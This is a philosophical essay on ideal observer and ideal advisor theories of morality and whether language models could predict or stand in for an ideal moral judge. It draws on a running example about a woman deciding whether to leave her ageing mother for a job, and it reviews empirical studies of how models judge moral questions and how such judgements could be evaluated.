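They prefer a Socratic advisor, which Lara and Deckers proposed in 2020. It would supply relevant facts, point out vague concepts, contradictions and signs of bias, and suggest how to carry out a decision after the user had made it. It might ask Ruth what she means by a fair share of the care, and whether she would accept the same arrangement in Martin's place. It could do this without having feelings or believing what it wrote. Landes and colleagues illustrate the point with a biologist whose colleague always jokes that she has got her statistics wrong. One day the joke makes her check, and she finds a mistake.

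One difficulty with this design is that a question can imply a verdict, as "Are you sure you want to leave your mother?" does. Another is that users have to take the machine seriously enough to think about its questions without obeying it. Landes and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would make choices harder, whereas companies usually build assistants to make them easier. Their evidence that skills decay with disuse comes from other skills, such as a 2020 study which found that habitual use of satellite navigation harms spatial memory. It is unknown whether moral judgement decays in the same way.

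Their argument also rests on the aim of making people better moral agents, which they explicitly distinguish from whether people end up doing the right thing. Often doing the right thing matters more. A transplant surgeon may learn a great deal from working out alone who should get a kidney, but the patients would prefer him to get it right, and Ruth's mother would feel the same about the stairs.

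The case against deference would apply equally to an ideal observer that answered questions, since people who obeyed it would get no more practice at judging for themselves than people who obeyed a chatbot. The case therefore limits what people should do with even an excellent verdict, but it doesn't show that a model's verdicts are far from an ideal judge's. A Socratic advisor doesn't need to approximate an ideal judge, because a good question can help someone who would be right to reject the advisor's opinion.

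The objections about unlikeness do bear on the approximation itself, and their force depends on what the model is supposed to be:

| Objection | Philosophers' ideal judge | Model meant to be the judge | Model meant to predict the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its wishes have no authority over the person | Serious if full information changes the judge's character; weaker if the judge keeps the person's values or stays within her reach | Stronger, since the model never shared her motives | Depends on the authority of the judge it predicts and on its accuracy |
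| It pities or despises her | Serious for advisor theories, which can't require goodwill without circularity | Weaker, since training can supply goodwill, though the model may repeat other people's pity | A source of error, if pitying outsiders wrote much of the text |
| It isn't an improved version of her | No force: an advisor starts as the person, and an observer needs no original | Decisive against an ideal advisor; no force against an ideal observer | A source of error that better evidence about her can reduce |
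| It has no reactions | No force, since the theory gives the judge a human psychology | Decisive if approval requires feeling; open if a steady preference is enough | Weak, though the model can't consult feelings of its own in unfamiliar cases |

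## Why idealise the judge, and would all ideal judges agree?

Most objections to ideal judges are about the qualities philosophers have added to ordinary judges. People readily accept that Ruth should have a say in what is good for her, but many balk at giving that say to a version of Ruth who knows everything. The added qualities therefore need a justification, and *Why idealize?* (Enoch 2005) argues that most theories of this kind don't have one.

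### Enoch's watch

A man who wants to know the time can make his watch more reliable by charging the battery or cleaning the mechanism. This makes sense because the time doesn't depend on his watch. If the time were whatever his watch showed, he would have no reason to charge the battery. Even if the hands stuck at ten past four all evening, "that this is the reading would make it right".

The same goes for judges. Suppose it is wrong for Ruth to go, however anyone reacts. A judge who doesn't know about her mother's falls, or who is fond of Ruth, may then fail to notice the wrongness, which is a good reason to want an informed and impartial judge. But if a judge's disapproval makes it wrong for her to go, there is no independent wrongness for an ignorant judge to miss. Enoch asks why the informed judge's disapproval should then count for more than an ignorant one's, or Martin's. His challenge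 applies to theories on which the judge's response constitutes the truth, but not to those on which the response only tracks it.

Sobel summarises four answers that Enoch considers to the question of why we should idealise the judge. The natural answer is that informed judges are more likely to be right, but only someone who thinks the judge is tracking a truth that doesn't depend on the judge can use it.

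A defender might say instead that idealised theories give more plausible results. A theory based on people's actual desires implies that the woman who longs to marry her incompatible sweetheart would benefit from doing so. A theory based on what she would want if she were better informed avoids this implication. Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that an idealised theory would give the right answer in every case. He replies that philosophers could devise many theories that give the same answers, so a theory needs further support. If they add the information requirement only because the theory gives bad answers without it, the requirement is ad hoc. Sobel doubts that this is their motive, because someone who wanted to rig a theory would be unlikely to choose a judge whose wishes are so hard to work out.

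Another answer appeals to Lewis's observation that people already trust their desires more once they have fully imagined an option. Enoch accepts this, but thinks the best explanation is that people believe, perhaps wrongly, in values that exist independently of them, and regard careful imagining as a way to detect those values. If he is right, their trust supports the view that the reason to idealise the judge is to track independent values.

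Enoch admits that his argument leaves one reply undamaged, a revisionary view that he doesn't endorse. A philosopher can concede that ordinary people think of value as independent of them, say that they are mistaken, and offer the responses of an ideal judge as the best available replacement. People could then go on imagining their options carefully, with a new account of what they are doing. Sobel considers Enoch's admission a large concession, because Lewis, Brandt and Railton all offered their theories in roughly this spirit. Firth could not use the reply as easily, since he claimed to be describing what people already mean by "right".

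### Wanting the thing as it is

Sobel thinks Enoch overlooked the best reason for idealising. He asks how one would find out which flavour of ice cream somebody likes best. A careful tester would have her clean her palate between flavours, make sure she was equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that her morning toothpaste didn't spoil the same flavour in every round. The tester could do all this without having any opinion about which flavour should win. The precautions give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour, and what a flavour tastes like is a fact that involves no value judgement.

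Information does the same for desires. Suppose Ruth wants the job because she pictures a bright office and colleagues who go out together on Fridays, but the office is in a basement and everyone goes straight home. In a sense, she wants a different job, one that doesn't exist. A desire that would survive an accurate picture of the job, including how it would feel to do it, is a desire for the job as it is. Sobel argues that anyone who thinks a person's good depends on what she wants already has a reason to prefer such desires, without assuming that the job is good or bad for Ruth.

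Sobel mentions a further reason to idealise but sets it aside. Desires formed with full information depend as much as possible on reason, so one could say that a fully informed person is more rational. But Lewis required only accurate imagination, and Bernard Williams only the absence of false beliefs. Neither required knowing every truth, which suggests to Sobel that they cared about what an option is like.

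Sobel also denies that these theories ought to start from actual desires. Enoch argued that philosophers tie a person's good to her desires so that it won't be alien to her, and that only her actual desires can guarantee this. Sobel answers that people don't feel alienated from a good merely because they haven't discovered it yet. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be strange for a visitor to refuse their advice because it might give her new desires. Parents make the same assumption when they tell a child to try something because he might like it.

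Enoch wasn't persuaded. His rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, opens with the same complaint, that philosophers who base normative facts on people's responses seldom count all the responses people actually have.

Sobel's reply seems good, but he applies it only to theories of a person's own good, and it justifies requiring only information and imagination. Firth also wanted his observer to be disinterested and dispassionate. Martin might know exactly what Ruth's going would involve and disapprove of it because he is angry with her. His disapproval would be directed at her going as it really is, so the ice-cream test doesn't disqualify it. A defender of Firth could borrow Hume's general point of view and say that a reaction counts as *moral* only if it comes from a standpoint people can share. This justifies impartiality without assuming any moral truths, but it doesn't obviously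 justify all six of Firth's attributes, or omniscience that extends to distant planets.

### The colour of a car under a street lamp

Marko Jurjako defends idealisation with a comparison to colour. On one common view, for a car to be red is for it to look red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. The same car may look brown under an orange street lamp, but people ignore this when they judge its colour. They have, in effect, idealised the observer without believing in a colour that is independent of all observers. In *Normative reasons*, Jurjako argues that a theory can answer Enoch in this way if it can distinguish appearance from reality. He thinks talk about reasons presupposes only that people can get their reasons wrong, not that reasons exist independently of everyone's responses.

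Jaffro, in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, doubts that moral judgments are like perceptions of colour. A red surface produces a perception in whoever looks at it, whereas someone who judges that Ruth ought to stay has weighed several considerations and is answerable for how she weighed them. Sun (2026), in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, a commentary on Jurjako's later book, asks for a clearer case for such theories.

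The two idealisations also differ in how far they go. Most people have normal eyesight and can look at the car again in daylight, but nobody has ever been in the condition of Firth's observer. The comparison therefore supports modest judges like Ben-Moshe's, who know enough for the case in hand, more than it supports omniscient ones.

### Which ideal should a model predict?

A language model that only predicts an ideal judge's verdicts can get them wrong. What Firth's observer would think of Ruth's going doesn't depend on what the model writes, so developers have a reason to correct the model's ignorance and its habit of flattering users, since both can make its predictions less accurate.

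Enoch's challenge applies to the choice of which judge the model should predict. Suppose the job would do Ruth a great deal of good, slightly more than the total harm her going would do to Martin and their mother. Campbell's observer, whose central trait is impartial concern for welfare, might approve of her going. Ben-Moshe's spectator would imagine himself in Martin's place and might share his resentment at being left to cope. A developer has to choose one of these judges, or another, before she can say whether the model's prediction was good.

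If she chooses the judge whose verdicts seem right to her, she is relying on her own moral opinions, and attributing them to an ideal judge only makes them sound more impressive. If she chooses for some other reason, such as one judge being easier to predict, she has to explain why predictability matters to right and wrong. Sobel gives her a reason to choose an informed judge, and Hume a reason to choose an impartial one, but Campbell's and Ben-Moshe's judges are each informed and impartial, so neither reason helps her choose between them. She could take the revisionary option and announce that her company uses "right" to mean what one of these judges would approve of. That would at least be open, but Martin could then ask why he should use the word in the company's sense.

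A bolder claim is that the model's own verdict makes an act right. If so, a new version of the model could change Ruth's duties overnight, even though nothing had happened to her mother. If the model's answer to Ruth was that she was right to go, and its answer to Martin was that she was wrong to go, both answers would be true. A developer who trained the model to stop flattering people would be changing what is right rather than correcting a mistake, and she would have no moral reason to do it, because the earlier verdicts were just as correct while they lasted. Permanently freezing one version of the model would keep Ruth's duties stable, but it would not explain why that version should be the one to freeze.

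Most people tempted by the claim would probably say they mean a future model without its faults. But calling something a fault assumes that there was something to get right. Sobel's argument covers factual errors, since a model that believes the mother has a live-in nurse has judged a different case from Ruth's. It doesn't cover flattery, because a model can have all the facts right and still side with the user. The comparison with colour doesn't help much either. People agree on daylight for judging colours, but they have no agreed conditions for consulting a chatbot, and its answers vary between a company's website and its programming interface.

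### If ideal judges disagree

According to Firth's theory, an act is wrong if every ideal observer would disapprove of it. The theory therefore relies on ideal observers reacting alike. The attributes Firth lists should help, because they remove the most common causes of moral disagreement: false beliefs, dull imaginations, self-interest and favouritism. But the observers must also be "otherwise normal", and normal people differ. One may be more troubled by a broken promise and another by a lonely old woman, even if neither has missed any facts.

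Brandt had found an apparent case of this. He had studied the ethics of the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona, and reported that their children tied birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died. The adults saw nothing much wrong with it. Brandt looked for a difference in belief that would explain their attitude, such as the idea that birds don't feel pain, but couldn't find one. He concluded that two groups might agree on the facts and still disagree morally. This is only one case, and as an outsider he may have missed a belief that the Hopi did not think to mention.

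Suppose that seven in ten ideal observers would disapprove of Ruth's going and the rest would not. On Firth's analysis, her going is then not wrong, because an act is wrong only if every possible ideal observer would disapprove of it. If whatever isn't wrong is permissible, Ruth wins her argument with Martin, and a single ideal observer who didn't disapprove would have been enough. The analysis therefore implies that very little is wrong, unless ideal observers agree remarkably well.

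Brandt was more willing than Firth to let moral truth be relative. If fully informed and impartial people would still disagree, conflicting moral opinions might be equally valid, each relative to the people whose informed attitudes support it. This avoids making Ruth right by default, but it gives up Firth's absolutism. If Martin uses "wrong" to refer to ideal judges with a temperament like his, and Ruth uses it to refer to judges with one like hers, they may not disagree at all.

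Michael Smith argues that all ideal agents must want not to interfere with one another. If his argument works, ideal judges would agree on some questions, such as whether Martin may hide the letter offering Ruth the job. But the argument doesn't seem to settle whether Ruth may accept the job, because neither going nor staying obviously interferes with anyone's abilities in Smith's sense.

### One person, many ideal selves

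Ideal advisor theories don't need different people's advisors to agree, but idealised versions of the same person might still disagree. Ruth could become fully informed in many ways, and Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that the resulting Ruths would all want the same things. Carlsmith had leaned towards the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value, but in this essay he argues that the view can't do all that its supporters hope.

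Some of the divergence comes from the order of events. A man might meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency in Delaware, and so move there, read Seneca and spend time with her libertarian friends. Had he met someone else first, he would have turned out differently. Carlsmith sees no guarantee that order stops mattering once the information is complete. One Ruth-Plus might read a hundred memoirs by carers before learning anything about the city, while another learned about the city first. Both would end up knowing the same facts, but what each read first might still affect how she interpreted them.

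Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no false statements or bad arguments but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. Full information seems to include having read the book. He would now say that the novel would corrupt him, but after reading it he would say it had opened his eyes. If his values were independent of his reactions, one of these descriptions would be correct. But on the view Carlsmith is examining, the altruist's idealised reactions are supposed to determine his values, so he first has to decide whether the idealisation includes reading the novel.

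So somebody has to choose the procedure, and Carlsmith considers three ways to do it. One is to look for a procedure that is best whatever the person cares about. Full information is the obvious candidate, but a fully informed judge still has to settle conflicts between her desires, and facts alone don't determine how. If theorists add that she should do this calmly or with empathy, they have to explain why that is better, and Carlsmith thinks they will rely on their own values to do so.

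The theorist could instead use the procedure that the actual person favours, but Ruth may not favour any single one. She might want to decide as her mother would on some days and as her most ambitious friend would on others. Even if she had a settled preference, the theory would treat it as the one thing about her that could not be mistaken, although she might well drop it on learning that the procedure would lead her to stop caring about her brother.

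The remaining option is the procedure she would favour if she were idealised, but this is circular, because idealising her already requires a procedure. It is like telling a committee that can't agree on a voting method to use whichever one the best method would select. A weaker rule requires only that the person who results from a procedure would approve of it, but this excludes almost no procedures. Someone brainwashed into valuing only paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing, because it led him to value them.

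Carlsmith allows that the various procedures might converge, and that it may not matter much if they don't. None of his plausible ideal selves wants to spend his life eating bricks, so he can safely say that doing so would be a mistake. Similarly, Ruth's ideal selves might all think she should phone her mother more often but disagree about the job. Where they disagree, Carlsmith thinks no further fact about them settles what she should do. They are candidate advisors, and it is up to her which of them to listen to. When a friend of Carlsmith's was upset that his own ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend was free to reject that self.

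If Ruth's ideal selves would be evenly divided over the job, a model that forecasts what Ruth-Plus would want is wrong to answer with a confident "take it", however much it knows about her, because there is no single answer to forecast. An accurate forecast would be that she could become either a woman who was glad she went or one who was glad she stayed.

### Do models converge?

People who hope that ideal judges would agree sometimes look for evidence in language models. More capable models have more information and reason better, so if information and clear thinking led judges to the same verdicts, one might expect the best models' verdicts to converge.

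In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) tested 21 models from six companies on 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour. In one, a girl laughs at another pupil who has forgotten her lines in the school play. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The models rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). A nationally representative sample of Americans had rated the same descriptions for an earlier study.

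Models and people ranked the types of offence in roughly the same order. But on average the models judged cruelty, unfairness and restrictions of liberty more severely than the Americans did, and were more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and what the survey treats as violations of sanctity. The gap was widest for disloyalty. Within each company's range, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings. The models also clustered by company, with most of OpenAI's far from the rest, and Kirgis concludes that more capable models also differ more from one another.

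Differing from the average American doesn't count against an approximate ideal judge, since Firth's observer would presumably differ too. The differences between companies' models are a bigger problem for anyone who expects ideal judges to agree. But the more capable models mostly moved in the same direction, towards care, fairness and liberty and away from loyalty and authority. This may be the direction in which better-informed judges move, or the models may simply have moved towards one side of an existing dispute. Psychologists who use the same categories have found that American liberals put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all the categories more equally. Kirgis also suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers deliberately reward.

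Kirgis calls his results preliminary. He used a fairly small set of questions and a single human survey, and he could not tell which stage of training produced the differences. All the models he tested are now old. In Takemoto's larger comparison, which used dilemmas about who should live or die, bigger models came closer to human preferences, so the direction of the trend seems to depend on the questions.

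Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, used a method from economics to test whether models have stable moral preferences and whether different models share them. He gave 39 models five questions, each with answers from 0 to 5, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, or to risk harming a few people to save many. In each of 161 rounds, a model had to pick one combination of answers from a new set of 100. It might have to give up its preferred answer about lying to keep its preferred answer about risk, as a shopper on a budget gives up one item to buy another.

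If a model chooses combination A when B is available, its later choices shouldn't imply that it prefers B to A. Few sets of choices are perfectly consistent, so Seror compared each model with simulated choosers that picked at random from the same menus. Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95% of the random choosers, and about two would be expected by luck alone. So some models had something like stable preferences, but the choices of most of the 39 were not distinguishable from random ones on this test.

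To see whether the seven models agreed, Seror repeatedly mixed about 20 choices from each and sorted the models into groups whose combined choices were consistent. Two models landed in the same group 30% of the time on average, with pairs ranging from 24% to 48%. He describes this as a shared core with real variation. His estimates of the models' ideal answers ranged from 2.2 to 3.06, close to the middle of the scale. This is a kind of agreement, but a model that avoids taking sides will also answer near the middle. Seror says the shared core may come from regularities in the training text and is not evidence of a universal moral faculty.

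In 2026, a forum user posted informal tests that showed more striking agreement, using some 20 to 30 exchanges with several chatbots, including Gemini 3 and Grok 4. The user told the models to be rational, unbiased and guided by evidence, then asked what matters. The models repeatedly answered that consciousness, suffering and well-being do. When they had to choose between schools of ethics, they favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes. A version of Mistral whose post-training had left it willing to explain how to build a bomb gave much the same answers as the others. This suggests that training models to be harmless doesn't fully explain the pattern.

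However, the answers depended on how the user asked. The bare question "Does anything matter?" drew nihilistic or existentialist replies, while replies to a request to answer as the average philosopher would included more about virtue and justice. People who write about being rational, unbiased and guided by evidence when they discuss ethics often already think that suffering and well-being are what count, so a prompt in their vocabulary may elicit their conclusions. The user doubts that this fully explains the answers, since a few shorter prompts without that vocabulary produced similar ones. It is hard to tell how much the vocabulary mattered, because there were so few exchanges and no base models were tested.

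### What agreement among models is worth

Suppose ten models all judge that Ruth may go. Each model has a 60% chance of matching an ideal judge's verdict, and the two possible verdicts were equally likely before anyone asked the models. If the models reached their answers independently, their agreement would be very strong evidence. The chance that all ten would be right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, while the chance that all ten would be wrong is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%. The first is about 58 times the second, so there would be a 98% chance that the verdict is right.

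The models aren't independent, though. They have learned from many of the same books and websites, and some developers train their models on text that other companies' models wrote. Let c be the probability that all ten took their answer from one common source, which is itself right 60% of the time. The probability that the unanimous verdict is right is then

[0.6c + 0.6¹⁰(1 − c)] / [0.6c + 0.6¹⁰(1 − c) + 0.4c + 0.4¹⁰(1 − c)]

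| Probability of a common source (c) | Probability that the unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 100% | 60% |

A 10% chance of a common source is enough to make agreement among ten models hardly more informative than one model's answer. Models this unreliable would very rarely all agree if they were independent, so when they all agree, the most likely explanation is that their answers came from the same source. More accurate models would agree more often without copying, so a small chance of a common source would weaken the evidence from their agreement less. But a prejudice found throughout the training text would mislead all of them, just as a shared bias misleads a majority of any size.

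A defender of response-dependence might object that it doesn't matter if the models' agreement has a common source. Ideal observers' agreement would also have a common source in human psychology, and on Firth's theory it would constitute moral truth rather than be evidence of it. This is correct about ideal observers, but the models share more than human psychology. They also share the opinions of people who write a great deal in English and a few companies' preferences about how an assistant should sound. An ideal observer's reactions needn't reflect either of these.

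Agreement between models would mean more if they had first disagreed. One model might be trained mainly on writing from societies where grown children are expected to live with their parents, and another on writing from places where they are expected to leave. At first the two might give opposite verdicts on Ruth. If they moved towards the same verdict as they learned more about her mother's health, Martin's evenings and the job, a shared starting point could not explain their agreement. Developers would also have to keep the two models' later training separate, because otherwise the models might agree only because both had learned to sound like the same assistant.

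If the two models never agreed, that would not refute Firth, because neither is an ideal observer and at least one might still be mistaken. Brandt could say that each had correctly predicted the verdicts of its own society's ideal judges. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know what well-informed, impartial people from the two societies would say, and whether more information would bring them closer to agreement than it brought the models.

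## How could anyone check a model's verdicts against an ideal judge's?

Nobody can put Ruth's case to an ideal judge and compare the answer with a model's. To check a model, researchers have to use a substitute, such as readers' preferences or the conclusions people reach after learning more. A model could do well against any of these substitutes and still give verdicts an ideal judge would reject.

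### What people can know about an ideal observer

Philosophers raised the same difficulty about human judges. In a passage that Kawall quotes in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, Linda Zagzebski allows that people may be able to make themselves impartial by trying. She finds it much harder to imagine being omniscient and omnipercipient, let alone to work out how one would then react. Sayre-McCord worries, on Hume's behalf, that nobody can anticipate such a being's reactions, and the same problem arises when people disagree. If they disagree about how Ruth's character affects everyone she deals with, they will disagree in the same way about how an ideal observer would react, so appealing to the observer won't settle their disagreement.

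Kawall's reply, that people need only predict the observer, relies on reliabilism, roughly the view that a person knows something if her belief is true and she reached it by a method that usually produces true beliefs. She needn't be certain or know that her method is reliable. Kawall argues that if she had to know this, she would also have to know that she knew it, and so on without end. He thinks people meet the reliabilist standard in ordinary cases. Someone who hears about an act of torture can tell that an ideal observer would disapprove, and can explain why by citing the suffering and similar cases. People will sometimes predict wrongly because they lack a crucial fact, such as the real motives of a very good liar, but Kawall thinks every plausible moral theory has cases like that.

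A model could be reliable in the same sense if its verdicts usually matched an ideal observer's, whether or not anyone had checked. An untested thermometer from a junk shop may also be accurate, but a parent whose child is feverish will still want to test it first. Ruth likewise needs some evidence that the model is reliable, and reliabilism doesn't provide any.

Kawall's evidence for people's reliability doesn't easily apply to a model either. He points to well-informed people of good character, such as Dorothy Day, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that more information would change their minds about what matters. These people already have some of the ideal observer's qualities, but it is disputed whether a language model has any of them, so the burden of proof falls on whoever recommends the model.

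Kawall also distinguishes what is right from what a person is justified in doing, given what she could have known, and testers need the same distinction. If Ruth never mentions the pills that made her mother dizzy, a model that advises her to stay may be wrong about what she ought to do and still have given the best answer available. A fair tester would judge the verdict by the facts in the prompt and separately assess whether the model asked about medicines.

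### Which advice do people prefer?

A simple test is to show people a model's moral advice beside a human's and ask which is better. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) did this with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The researchers asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain why ten acts were or weren't wrong. The acts included robbing someone at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers kept the best student answer for each act, and 286 American adults compared it with GPT-4's first answer without being told that a computer had written one of them.

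The participants preferred GPT-4's answers on most measures. Out of ten choices, the median participant picked GPT-4 as the more intelligent writer three more times than the student, and agreed with GPT-4 two more times. Overall, they rated neither source as more compassionate. After learning that a chatbot had written half the answers, 80% of participants identified its answers more than half the time. Many said they recognized them by their word choice and length. GPT-4's answers were about a quarter longer on average, so part of the preference may have been for fuller explanations. On cases like armed robbery, which hardly anyone defends, participants were mostly comparing two explanations of a verdict they already accepted.

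In 2025, Dillion and colleagues tested a later model, GPT-4o, against a stronger standard, the advice that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gives readers in *The Ethicist*, his *New York Times* column. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) reports that people rated GPT-4o's advice above both Appiah's and that of a representative sample of people. Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns, and that laypeople might miss subtle flaws in a model's reasoning.

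Meincke and colleagues therefore used twenty columns that appeared after GPT-4's release, and recruited 17 academics and clergy, 69 business students and 100 online participants as raters. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that style would matter less. The raters found GPT-4's and Appiah's advice about equally useful, and they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time when they had to pick one. The academics and clergy chose GPT-4's 55.5% of the time, but only eleven of them took part in this comparison, so the true rate for such experts could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three-quarters.

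In a larger experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues varied what participants knew about the source of the advice. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% wanted to hear from a human expert. Of those who read both answers with the sources labelled, 53.2% preferred Appiah's, compared with 46.3% of those who read them without labels. Both groups read the same advice, so the labels seem to have changed some preferences.

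None of these preferences shows that the model's advice was right. Suppose GPT-4 and Appiah reached the same verdict on sixteen of the twenty dilemmas, and readers chose GPT-4's answer 60% of the time on those because they liked how it was written. On the other four, where the verdicts differed, suppose they chose GPT-4's only 45% of the time. GPT-4 would still win overall:

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 45% = 57%

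This invented split gives the same percentage that Meincke and colleagues found, yet in it readers thought the model worse whenever the two advisers disagreed about what to do. To rule out this possibility, researchers would have to report the results for those dilemmas separately.

Developers also train assistants to produce answers that people like, so a high rating may show only that the training worked. A new group of readers with the same tastes as the original raters wouldn't be an independent check. Aharoni and colleagues worry that people will accept harmful moral guidance because it is convincing. The better a model writes, the weaker its popularity is as evidence that its verdicts are right.

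Ratings would be stronger evidence if the raters had shown that they could recognise bad advice. Researchers could take a sound answer to Ruth and write a second version that reads just as well but overlooks her mother's falls. If most raters missed the omission, their preferences between a model and a philosopher would be weak evidence of which gave better advice. Even raters who caught every such error could share a prejudice, and would then prefer an adviser with the same prejudice.

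### Judging the reasons

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that agreement with people's moral verdicts doesn't show moral competence. They compare it to a system that perfectly predicts people's answers to arithmetic questions, which would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that dividing a number always makes it smaller. They divide moral judgment into five tasks: picking out the morally relevant facts, weighing them, explaining why each matters, reaching a conclusion, and saying what further information would help.

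This is the experiment, first posted in 2025, that tested models on published stories and then on new ones full of irrelevant details. Nearly 600 members of the public in each part compared answers two at a time. From their choices, the researchers estimated a score β for each source, with the human answers set at zero. The chance that a rater prefers a model's answer to the human one is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

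The table converts the scores for the first task (picking out the relevant facts) into these chances. A dash means the difference from the human answers was not statistically significant.

| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

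Kilov and colleagues compared each model's first answer to a story with the best of several human answers, which favored the humans. On the new stories, the models' explanations and conclusions were about as good as people's, so their weakness lay mainly in noticing and weighing the facts. That weakness matters for Ruth because she will describe the job and the city at length but may mention only once, in passing, that her mother now sleeps downstairs.

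The experiment also included moral philosophers, and the raters thought their answers were no better than other people's. Philosophers may have no special skill with everyday problems, or members of the public may be unable to recognise that skill, in which case they are poor judges of models as well. We can't tell from the experiment's design which explanation is right.

All six models date from 2024 and early 2025. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* is more favourable about later models, which its author thinks are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. The essay suggests that doubters try their own dilemmas on a capable model. That is a good way to discover what a model can do, but a reader who tries it is another rater judging how convincing an answer sounds.

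Experts could mark the verdicts instead, if researchers could decide which experts to trust. MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, learned from a single ethicist. She scored the possible responses to each case on four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) and said which response was right. The program then searched for a rule that explained all her verdicts. As *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains, the program could at best approximate what that ethicist would advise, and it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Marking a model against an expert panel has the same problem, because a high mark shows only that the model agrees with the panel.

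Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) think in *Beyond Verdicts* that researchers should mostly stop looking for correct answers to mark models against. Of the 69 papers they reviewed that tested models' moral abilities, 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference answer. But reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems, and combining their opinions can produce nonsense. Suppose three judges agree that Ruth may go if and only if her mother would be safe and Martin's share of the care would be fair.

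| | Would her mother be safe? | Would Martin's share be fair? | May Ruth go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's verdicts are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. A model that matched the majority on every question would give the verdicts that Ruth has met both conditions for going and that she may not go. An ideal observer would never contradict itself like this, so the majority is a poor substitute for one even when every judge has thought carefully.

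Snoswell and colleagues would hold a model to the standards that people hold each other to in a society whose members disagree. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should have adequate reasons for them, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. These are sensible requirements for an adviser, but they set a lower standard than Firth's. Two models could meet all four even if one told Ruth to stay and the other told her to go. Somebody also has to decide which verdicts are outside the acceptable range, and will use her own moral views to do it.

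The requirement about reasons is the most useful of the four for testing an approximate ideal judge, provided the reasons a model gives are the ones that led to its verdict. None of the 69 papers checked whether they are. Suppose a model writes that Ruth may go because a retired nurse next door looks in on her mother every day. A tester could start by deleting the nurse from the story and asking again. If the verdict stays the same, the nurse may never have mattered. But one deletion isn't conclusive, because more than one fact may be enough to support the verdict. In Campbell's story of the lilies, for example, either the wife's smile or her laugh was enough to win the observer's approval. The tester would also have to delete the other facts that might support Ruth's going, separately and together.

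In February 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities set out a programme for such tests in the *Nature* paper *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. In an article by his university's news service (UAB Reporter, 2026), the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, distinguishes moral *performance*, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral *competence*, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations. He thinks studies of which advice people prefer can show only performance.

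According to UAB Reporter, the roadmap recommends asking questions that a model can't answer from memory, such as one in which artificial insemination makes a father his own half-brother. It also recommends altering each question in ways that should affect the verdict and ways that shouldn't. For example, a lie to a spouse becomes more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but not if it is told on a Monday. May doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, though he thinks later ones might be.

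Even someone who only wants a model to predict an ideal judge's verdicts has reason to look at more than its performance. She can't test it on every kind of case it will meet, and a good record on familiar cases is weaker evidence about new ones if the model wasn't responding to the relevant facts.

### Hiding the judge's identity

Some details should never affect a verdict, including how the tester labels the options. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". Testers therefore need to vary the labels and the order of the options before they conclude anything from a change in a model's verdict.

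Neuman proposes varying who the model is told it is. A tester would first give it no identity, then tell it that it is rich or poor, an employer or a worker, and then put it behind Rawls's veil of ignorance by telling it that it doesn't know which of the affected people it will be. He also suggests asking about invented groups, which he names the Orins, the Belans and the Taves, because a question about real groups may prompt the model to repeat a familiar political argument.

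Suppose these groups live in one country, whose government has to choose between two plans for old people's home care. The table shows how many hours of care an old person in each group would get each week.

| Group | Share of old people | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orins | 70% | 12 | 9 |
| Belans | 20% | 8 | 8 |
| Taves | 10% | 2 | 6 |

A model with no assigned identity chooses Plan B and writes that a just society protects its most vulnerable members. All four of Neuman's explanations fit this answer: genuine abstraction, corpus averaging, the dominant discourse of educated professionals, and post-training. Further tests could help distinguish between them.

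| What the tester does | Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the model that it is an Orin, then that it is a Tave, and asks which plan is just | Plan B both times | Any of the four, but a change of plan would count against genuine abstraction |
| Raises the Taves' hours under Plan A from 2 to 7 | Switches to Plan A | Genuine abstraction, since Plan A is now better for the worst off |
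| The same | Stays with Plan B | A learnt preference for plans that look more equal, from professional writing or post-training |
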